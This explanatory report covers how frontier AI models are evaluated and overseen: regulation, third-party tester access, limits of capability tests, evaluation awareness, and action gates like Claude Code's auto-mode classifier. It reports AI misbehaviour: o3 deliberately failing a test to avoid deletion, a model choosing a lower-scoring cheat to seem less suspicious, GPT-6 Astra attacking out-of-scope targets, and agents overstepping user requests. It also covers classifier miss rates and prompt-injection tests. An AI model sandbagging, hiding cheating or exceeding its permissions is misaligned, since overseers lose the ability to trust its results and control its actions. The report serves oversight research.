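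*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October. Google explained its safety approach the same day in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The defenders therefore had a 13-day head start. That is enough to find and report some flaws, but hospitals often take much longer to install a software update.

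Google made one decision about unrestricted access to Argon for a small group and another about restricted access for everyone, so it would be misleading to say simply that Argon passed or failed. Google wrote the thresholds and judged the results itself for both decisions. Outside testers supplied evidence but had no legal power to veto either decision.

### What companies have promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published frameworks that describe when they will test their models and what actions the results will trigger. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to keep the people who assess a model separate from those who develop it, and to make clear who is responsible for acting on the results. This helps when test results are unfavorable and a launch date is close. But both teams still answer to the same executives, and a company can rewrite its own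 framework.

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google committed to disclosing its models' capabilities and limitations and to being transparent about its risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported the following April that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without the promised model card, which would contain this kind of information. Google DeepMind said it had tested the model before release and that the report was "forthcoming". The tests may well have been thorough, but nobody outside the company could check.

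### The EU's rules for powerful models

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, and to reduce the risks they find. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Training compute is a crude guide to danger, but a company can calculate it before there is a model to test for dangerous abilities.

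The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show in another way that they meet them.

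That chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in particular: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Google's report on Argon covers the same four. Signatories must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, with the evaluation results and their reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

The Code goes further than the Act on outside evaluators. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model as well as testing it themselves. They can skip the independent testing only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators and found none, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

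The exception for a failed search could matter a lot, because qualified evaluators are scarce and the company initially decides who counts as qualified. A company that offered poor access or an unrealistic schedule might also get no suitable applicants, so the AI Office would have to ask what terms it had offered.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and obtain access to a model to test it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the test results.

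### California, New York and Washington

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

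The law does not require developers to use outside evaluators, and it sets no capability threshold of its own. It mainly makes a company's voluntary promises enforceable, so each developer must follow its own framework, even if that framework is weak. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

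The federal government has chosen a voluntary scheme, in which it invites companies to take part but cannot compel them. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework for testing advanced models, and the White House completed it by the August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and they are supposed to take place before the model is released.

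In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026) that the framework was still not public. Secrecy can make sense for the hacking tasks, since a developer could train its model on them. It is much harder to justify for the threshold, the list of participating companies or the consequences of a bad result. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge whether the framework is strict. The framework also covers only hacking, so a model could do well on every measure and still give dangerous help with biology.

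The table compares the four sets of rules.

| Rules | Who must test or disclose | Outside evaluators | Who checks, and the maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Code signatories must use them, with two exceptions | The AI Office; 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
| California | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Large developers must disclose how far they used them | The attorney general; $1 million per violation |
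| New York, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | No requirement to use them | An office in the Department of Financial Services; $3 million for repeat violations |
| US federal framework | Companies that choose to take part | The government invites companies to have models tested | No penalty for declining |

### What outside testers need

Several kinds of outside organisation test models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, names Apollo Research, METR and Irregular. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals, METR measures how well models carry out substantial tasks, and Irregular specialises in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

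Testers' access to a model varies widely. With black-box access, a tester can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and the development records.

Suppose a tester asks an AI company's model how to make a pathogen more infectious, and the model refuses. If the tester has only the public version, the refusal shows that the safeguards blocked this particular request. Testing a version without safeguards can show whether the model can produce the answer, and so how much damage a jailbreak or a theft could do. With access to internal records, the tester can also check whether the test questions were in the training data and whether the company left an unfavourable result out of its report.

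Testers also need time. An automated benchmark may take hours, but an uplift trial takes longer because testers have to recruit participants, run the sessions and grade the results. Hurel and colleagues note that testing before release usually involves development checkpoints, which are saved versions of an unfinished model. If the company keeps training the model, the version it releases may be more capable than the one the testers saw. A tester who gets a checkpoint a week before launch doesn't have time to run a proper trial or to repeat the important tests on the final version.

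The access an outside assessor needs depends on the purpose of the assessment. Hurel and colleagues cite three functions that the Frontier Model Forum has identified for outside assessments: confirming that the company's own tests were sound, testing its claims with independent methods, and adding skills or staff that the company lacks. An assessor mainly needs records to confirm past tests, but needs an unfiltered model and several weeks to run new ones.

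### The security risk of letting testers in

A company that grants this access is handing over some of its most valuable secrets. Hurel and colleagues identify seven risks:

- Someone steals the model.
- Someone reconstructs its abilities, for example by training another model on its answers.
- Someone tampers with the model.
- A method for bypassing the safeguards gets out.
- A tester exposes confidential material by accident.
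- An attacker steals a tester's login.
- A tester's access continues after the work has ended.

Deeper access to a model makes tests more informative but also tends to make leaks more harmful. A stolen login to an unfiltered version could give an attacker help with a weapon, while a login to the public version offers little more than any paying customer gets. An attacker who stole the weights would have that help permanently. Small evaluation firms may also be easier targets for a foreign intelligence service than the laboratory itself.

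Hurel and colleagues rate each risk for six types of access and match the risks with countermeasures. They recommend giving testers only the access a task requires, for a limited time, and assuming that an attacker will get in somewhere. Developers are responsible for some of the measures and evaluators for others. The ratings are informed judgements about what could go wrong, since there are few public incidents to count. They come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff from frontier laboratories, and Google supported the project.

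Testing on the company's own computers reduces the risk of theft of the model, but it lets the company watch what the testers do. The company could learn the test questions and train its next model to handle them, or object when testers investigate something embarrassing. An access agreement can limit this by keeping the testers' prompts and notes from the teams that train the model, and by letting the testers publish their main conclusions without the company's approval. Testers who were given only the filtered model should say so beside their results, because a finding of "no serious help" may be due more to the filter than to the model.

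## How far a capability test result can be trusted

Testers learn more from a success on a capability test than from a failure. If a model breaks into a simulated company network, it has the skill to do that. If it fails, the testers know only that their prompts, tools and time were not enough, and somebody else might get further. This is awkward for developers that want to release a model, because they usually have to show that the model lacks a capability.

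### From "did not" to "cannot"

*Declare and Justify*, a 2024 paper by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists what a developer has to assume before a model's failure on a capability test counts as evidence of safety. It treats misuse by people separately from harm by a model acting autonomously. The table gives the paper's three assumptions about existing models.

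| Assumption | How it could be false | Misuse by people | A model acting autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every way the model could cause harm | Nobody thought of a particular line of attack, so nobody tested it | Possibly justifiable, if testers can find every route that attackers could | Much harder to justify, because a model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the test task would also fail the real one | The model can cause the harm without the skill that the test measures | Possibly justifiable, with deep expertise in the field | No clear way to justify it |
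| Testers drew out the model's full ability | Better prompts, tools or training would raise the score | Possibly justifiable, if testers have advantages that attackers lack | No clear way to justify it, because testers must get close to the model's true limit |

Misuse is the easier case because testers only have to be better than potential attackers at drawing out what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, expect testers to outdo amateurs but not necessarily state hackers. If attackers steal the model's weights, they can retrain it just as the testers can.

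Companies also use tests to forecast what their next model will be able to do. They look for a weaker ability that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart identify seven further assumptions behind such forecasts. One of the least secure is that enough time passes between the warning sign and the danger to run a test. A sudden speed-up in progress shortens that time, and Anthropic saw signs of one in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that an index combining many benchmarks had recently risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which point Anthropic chose to divide the earlier trend from the later one.

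Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, and to stop development if the defence is inadequate. They acknowledge that nobody can yet justify the assumptions about autonomous models, so a strict version of this rule would probably halt frontier development. The disclosure requirement would be much easier to adopt on its own.

Success on a capability test doesn't establish how much risk a model poses either. Outside testers found that an early version of Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But the simulation had no active defenders, and a real attack also requires someone willing to attempt it and safeguards that fail to stop them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also warns that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a model has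 a hidden dangerous ability.

### Weak elicitation and later gains

Weak elicitation can make a model seem less capable than it is. In an old example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of the memory flaws in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software. According to Barnett and Thiergart, it exploited 71 per cent of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability applies only to one test set-up unless it comes with a description of how testers tried to draw the ability out.

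More computation at run time can have a similar effect. Mythos Preview's results on simulated attacks were still improving when it reached the testers' limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic therefore called these results a lower bound. It said the same of an outside test of AI research skills, in which the model ran short of time for experiments.

One of the failures in that document may already be out of date. The outside testers reported that an early version of Mythos Preview could not finish a simulated attack on industrial control systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later found that the version released in April completed a simulation called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. This was probably the same simulation. If so, the result changed from failure to occasional success within about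 two months, through some mixture of a stronger version and better testing.

Few developers can show that their testers try as hard as an attacker would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework half marks on this point. The company listed suitable methods, such as fine-tuning the model, but did not explain why these would match a real attacker's efforts.

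### Tests that become too easy

A test can no longer distinguish strong models once they all score near the top, a problem known as saturation. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 puzzles from Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, and the model solved each one in all ten attempts. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough for frontier models.

A saturated benchmark, one on which models score close to the maximum, can hide large differences between them. In spring 2026, some people argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives two reasons why the models looked alike. Both had saturated many of the benchmarks, and some testers had used a weaker early version of Mythos Preview. Newer and harder benchmarks, including ExploitBench, then revealed a big gap.

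ExploitBench soon stopped being a hard test. In September, GPT-6 Astra got the maximum score even at the lowest reasoning setting tested, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Memory may explain part of that score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI also built a new version of the test from flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did far better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that much of the gain did not come from memory.

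Test designers can also give away answers by accident. In a protein test that OpenAI is now retiring, the model had to identify which of five candidates would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. Some unfinished versions of Astra inferred from the name of a software variable that only one was correct.

As tests become less informative, developers rely more on judgement. Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos Preview could double the pace of AI progress. Its technical staff reported in a survey that their own productivity had risen about fourfold on average, but Anthropic estimated that the pace of overall progress had less than doubled. It concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

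### Abilities and behaviour

The results so far all concern dangerous abilities, but developers also run behaviour tests, which examine what a model tends to do. An ability test of the model behind the recruitment agent might check whether it can break into a database, while a behaviour test might check whether it would delete records that nobody asked it to delete. O'Brien separates the two kinds of test in *Evaluation Awareness*, a report for the think tank IAPS, because a model that recognises them could distort each in a different way.

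A model's awareness that it is being tested does little to distort a capability test if the model still performs as well as it can, just as an exam can measure students who know they are sitting one. If the model holds back, the score is misleading. This awareness is a much bigger problem for behaviour tests, which are meant to show what the model would do if it treated the situation as real.

Anthropic checked Mythos Preview's written output and internal activity during behaviour tests for evaluation awareness (recognising that it is being tested). It found signs in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns, most of which did not mention a test, and another 9.4 per cent were unclear. The rate was only about 0.3 per cent in a sample of real coding work at Anthropic, so something in the test scenarios probably revealed that they were tests.

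A model's awareness that it is being tested can change the result. Apollo Research and OpenAI removed remarks about being in a test from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, and the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026). Anthropic suppressed internal signals of this awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model helped more often with misuse, but stayed below the level of the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

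Apollo Research saw little misbehaviour in its behaviour tests of GPT-6 Astra, but it did not regard this as substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned. The model's reasoning included references to being tested in 41 per cent of samples at one setting and 51 per cent at the highest setting. Apollo also had only three days for the work.

A model might also behave worse in a test than in reality if it suspects that it is being tested. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it may have taken more risks for that reason. According to OpenAI, AISI is running further experiments to find out whether it did.

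### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognizes it is being evaluated could spoil a capability test mainly by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. O'Brien reports that the model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test.

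That experiment gave the model an obvious reason to sandbag. To look for sandbagging in ordinary tests of dangerous abilities, Anthropic had another model screen 1,000 transcripts from Mythos Preview's tests, and a researcher read the 20 it flagged. Only one showed possible sandbagging. The model had found several ways to cheat and chose one with a worse score to look less suspicious. Judging by its written reasoning, it was trying to hide the cheating, not its ability. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic called the check "lightweight", and it would probably miss underperformance that looked like an honest mistake.

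In OpenAI's evaluation of sandbagging, testers told Astra to underperform, and its score on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* acknowledges that the model can escape detection when told to do this. These results don't show that Astra has ever underperformed on its own initiative, but a low score from a model that can underperform undetected needs support from other evidence.

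Testers can sometimes reveal a hidden ability by training the model further on examples of the task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this requires examples. Testers would have none for a type of attack that no person has discovered.

### How the Mythos Preview forecast held up

Outsiders can seldom check a developer's test results against later evidence, but they could with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic claimed a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and warned that wide access could speed up attacks. It therefore limited access to partners who would use the model for defence, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence two months later.

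The claim about exploiting flaws held up well. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports an improvement over earlier models, with the clearest gains in multi-step attacks.

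The claim about finding flaws is much harder to judge, partly because no unsaturated public benchmark measured this skill. Epoch AI counted serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations and found 142 per cent more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent more in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the partners were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

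Users' reports were mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. In curl, which is heavily audited software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

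Anthropic's warning about attacks remains largely untested because the company withheld Mythos Preview from the public, so nobody saw what attackers would have done with it. GPT-5.5 was considerably worse at exploiting flaws than the April version of Mythos Preview, so its launch without a catastrophe, which sceptics pointed to, is limited evidence that the warning was wrong. Precautions like this one remove some of the evidence that could show whether they were needed. Epoch AI's strongest finding compares test scores with other test scores, so whether a high score leads to actual harm remains mostly unchecked.

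### Safety margins and precautionary thresholds

A developer can allow for weak tests by acting before a score reaches the level it considers dangerous. The EU's Code of Practice requires safety margins that reflect the limits of the assessment. OpenAI builds in a margin by counting refusals as correct answers, because a model may be able to answer questions it refuses. On one test of practical biology knowledge, this adjustment raised Astra's score from 63 per cent to 90 per cent, above the 80 per cent threshold.

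The adjustment makes the score less informative, because a model that refuses more questions will look more capable even if it knows no more than its predecessor. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, an outside review, describes the few large jumps in Astra's biology results as likely artefacts of this method, and OpenAI mostly agrees. It is also unclear how wide a margin should be. For GPT-4 Turbo, the margin would have had to cover a fourteenfold rise in the share of flaws exploited at the first attempt.

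Developers can also treat a model as dangerous when they cannot rule out that it is, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it applied strong filters and access controls. OpenAI likewise treated Astra as highly capable in biology after it scored above the thresholds on three of four tests.

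Developers do not take this precaution for every threshold. Anthropic has a separate threshold for new weapons that could cause far more damage than past catastrophes. It judged that Mythos Preview had not reached it, largely because experts found the model's scientific judgement weak and no participant in a trial produced a plan without critical shortcomings. That conclusion still assumes that the model would have shown the capability in testing if it had it.

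When developers assess a new model by comparing it with an earlier one, mistakes in the earlier assessment can carry over. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that catastrophic risks from Claude Opus 4.8 remained low given its safeguards, and that the model was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview. If the assessment of Mythos Preview was wrong, the conclusion about Opus 4.8 could be wrong too.

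### Access to internals and more realistic tests

Apollo Research wants outside testers to have a model's raw reasoning, its internal activity, a version with fewer safeguards and permission to train it further. If a developer suppresses evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same. Apollo is in the business of testing models and would benefit from such rules, but its case is still persuasive, because nobody could have run the o3 experiment without editing the model's reasoning. In its work on Astra, Apollo had to use the older GPT-5.5 as a comparison because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

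Developers would have to build isolated facilities for this work and accept a greater risk of leaks. The methods are also immature. Anthropic used two techniques to detect awareness from internal activity, but one was noisy and agreed only weakly with the other. Anthropic could suppress awareness only to a limited degree before the model's output began to get worse. Even perfect access would not help with a threat that nobody had thought to test for.

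Testers can also make behaviour tests harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra continue them with simulated tools. An AI judge compared each simulated run with the original and mistook the simulation for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from several models. This method needs records of real use and may reveal little about tasks unlike those in the records.

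### Testing again after release

A test result becomes less reliable with age, because people keep finding better prompts and tools. Developers can repeat their tests when this happens, and can run the slow uplift trials they had no time for before the launch. Epoch AI's review came later, so it could use benchmarks and user reports that did not exist when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that institutions rely on a claim only as far as the evidence supports it. A regulator could apply this to capability tests by attaching conditions, including the token budget, to each conclusion, much as Brundage and colleagues propose for certificates. Developers would have to pay for testing throughout a model's life, and testers would need continuing access. According to O'Brien, there are still few validated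 methods for monitoring models in use.

Retesting helps most when the developer can still act on the result. A company can add filters to a model that runs on its own computers, or withdraw it, but neither step helps once the weights are public or stolen. Tests after release also come too late to prevent harm during training or internal use. Anthropic reviewed the alignment of an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use it widely, the first time it had done such a review. A day may be enough to notice obvious misbehaviour, but it is too short for an uplift trial or a serious search for hidden abilities.

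## Approving or blocking an agent's actions as it works

An action gate checks each step an agent proposes while it works, regardless of what earlier tests found about the underlying model. Users once made most of these decisions by clicking "approve", but AI companies increasingly leave them to a second AI model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that the company's coding agent would use automated review by default for individual and team subscribers.

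### From a proposed action to a log entry

An agent acts through tools, which are functions such as "send email" or "delete record" that other software carries out. The model only writes a request that names the tool and supplies the details, so a gate can approve or block the request before it reaches the tool. Yan (2026) built such a gate in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* as a proxy, a program that relays requests from the agent to its tools. Instructing the model to request approval before acting is much weaker, because the model can fail to follow the instruction.

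The gate then sorts the request. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying deny rules first, with absolute priority. Allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and a person decides on the rest. Whoever writes the rules has to consider whether an action can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. For the recruitment agent, an employer might ban exports of the personnel database, allow the agent to read CVs, and require a manager's approval for every rejection email.

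In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (an AI model that judges whether an action is safe) makes most of the approval decisions a person would otherwise make. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads, and edits to files inside the user's project, skip the classifier. Shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) and web requests normally go through it. A quick first check gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second check reasons through the case. On Anthropic's internal traffic, the first check alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, while the two together blocked 0.4 per cent.

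The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's requests, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. It also does not see the web pages and files the agent has read, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the user has to decide.

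Finally, the gate keeps a record. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum by the developer of an open-source gate, proposes logging each action, the agent's identity, the decision and the evidence behind it. Each entry would contain a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so an inspector could detect later changes to the log.

### Fixed rules, people, classifiers and sandboxes

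Fixed rules are fast and predictable, but they cover only what their author foresaw. The gate also has to identify which rule applies. Yan had an AI model sort 120 tools into categories by their names and descriptions, then simulated a rule banning each category. The bans missed 14 per cent of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 per cent of the others. None of the descriptions was deliberately misleading, so an attacker who wrote misleading ones could probably get more tools past the bans.

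A human reviewer can use knowledge that isn't in any rule, such as the fact that a manager has already promised an applicant an interview. But human review delays the agent, and reviewers' attention wanders. A classifier isn't subject to lapses of attention, though it can be wrong about what the user wanted.

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what an agent's actions can reach, so the actions don't have to be judged one by one. But Anthropic found it high-maintenance because somebody has to configure every new capability, and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation. The recruitment agent could rank CVs in a sandbox using a copy of the database, but it would have to leave the sandbox to email anyone.

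The table gives the likely result for five things the recruitment agent might do wrong.

| Action | Fixed rules | Human approval | Automated review | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a personnel record that nobody asked it to delete | Stopped, if a rule covers deletion | Stopped, if the reviewer is paying attention | Probably stopped, because no user message asks for it | Harmless, if the agent has only a copy |
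| Email an applicant's file to an unknown address | Stopped, if a rule limits recipients | Probably stopped, if the prompt shows the address and attachment | Probably stopped | Stopped, but so is all other email |
| Run a script that contains a mass deletion | Stopped only if a rule bans scripts | Often missed, because the prompt may show only the script's name | Possibly stopped, if the classifier can examine the script | Damage limited to what the script can reach |
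| Send a rejection to the wrong applicant | Missed, because the agent may email applicants | Stopped only if the reviewer checks the name | Probably missed | Missed, if email is allowed |
| Rank older applicants lower | Missed | Missed, unless the reviewer compares many applicants | Missed | Missed |

An employer can combine these methods. Fixed rules suit the few actions that should never happen, because a flat ban doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Anthropic has done something similar with "hard denies", actions that its classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address.

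### People and a classifier on the same commands

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Anthropic's automated review, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

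Testers also became less vigilant as sessions went on, blocking about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's blocking rate stayed flat.

Anthropic's published counts let readers work out how much using both checks would help, because they include the 800 commands that only the classifier blocked and the six that only the tester blocked.

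| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands. Requiring the tester's approval as well would have stopped six of them, lowering the miss rate from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent. At their overall detection rate, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to spot too, so it would be wrong to multiply the two miss rates as if the checks were independent.

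This calculation applies to people who approve a long series of mostly routine requests. Someone who saw only a few doubtful cases a day might do better, but the study did not test this.

The main result calls for caution because Anthropic sells the product and published the study to explain why it was changing the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where approving a dangerous command could not damage anything of theirs. A developer protecting a company's live database would probably be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more attentive, and the commands were not subtle. The gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is so large that these limits are unlikely to explain all of it.

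Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

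### What the classifier gets wrong

In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, Anthropic's classifier missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected that the action was dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The same error could occur if a manager told the recruitment agent to clear out old applications, meaning to archive them, and the agent proposed to delete them permanently.

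In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported. A miss rate is therefore informative only alongside the set of actions it was measured on, and a buyer should ask for results on tasks like its own.

Outside attackers can also target an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as a CV. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks switched off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Automated review made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the share of attacks that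 succeeded from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent.

Testing can also improve a classifier. Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking auto mode with synthetic examples, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo had kept some of them secret, which makes it less likely that Anthropic had only fixed the examples it was shown.

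### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many requests tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they engage more with a few meaningful choices than with many technical ones.

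*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do. For instance, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

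If a gate treats past approvals as instructions, approvals given out of fatigue can become permanent permission. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that how closely practitioners checked an agent depended on time pressure, trust and the importance of the task, so they advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. If a tired manager approves 30 emails in a row, the recruitment agent should not take that as permission to send the next one unchecked.

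Employers can reduce the problem by asking for approval less often and rotating the people who give it. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) suggests both, along with regular exercises using cases with known correct answers. An employer could occasionally insert a fake request to delete a personnel record, much as Anthropic did in its study, and see whether the manager refuses it.

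### When users write the rules

Standing rules let users decide in advance what an agent may do, which might avoid both fatigue and an opaque classifier. Yan tested such rules on 113 people without a software background. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, in which seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

The first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the others to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

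| Design | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Overreach requests that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides every action | 59.6 per cent | 18.0 | 40.3 per cent |
| A model refers some actions to a person | 53.9 per cent | 10.0 | 46.1 per cent |
| The user writes standing rules | 39.6 per cent | 10.9 | 66.8 per cent |

The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that decided every action and 14.5 points less than the group with model review. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

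Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Every action in the private information category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without stopping any useful work. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category, and only 10 chose "never".

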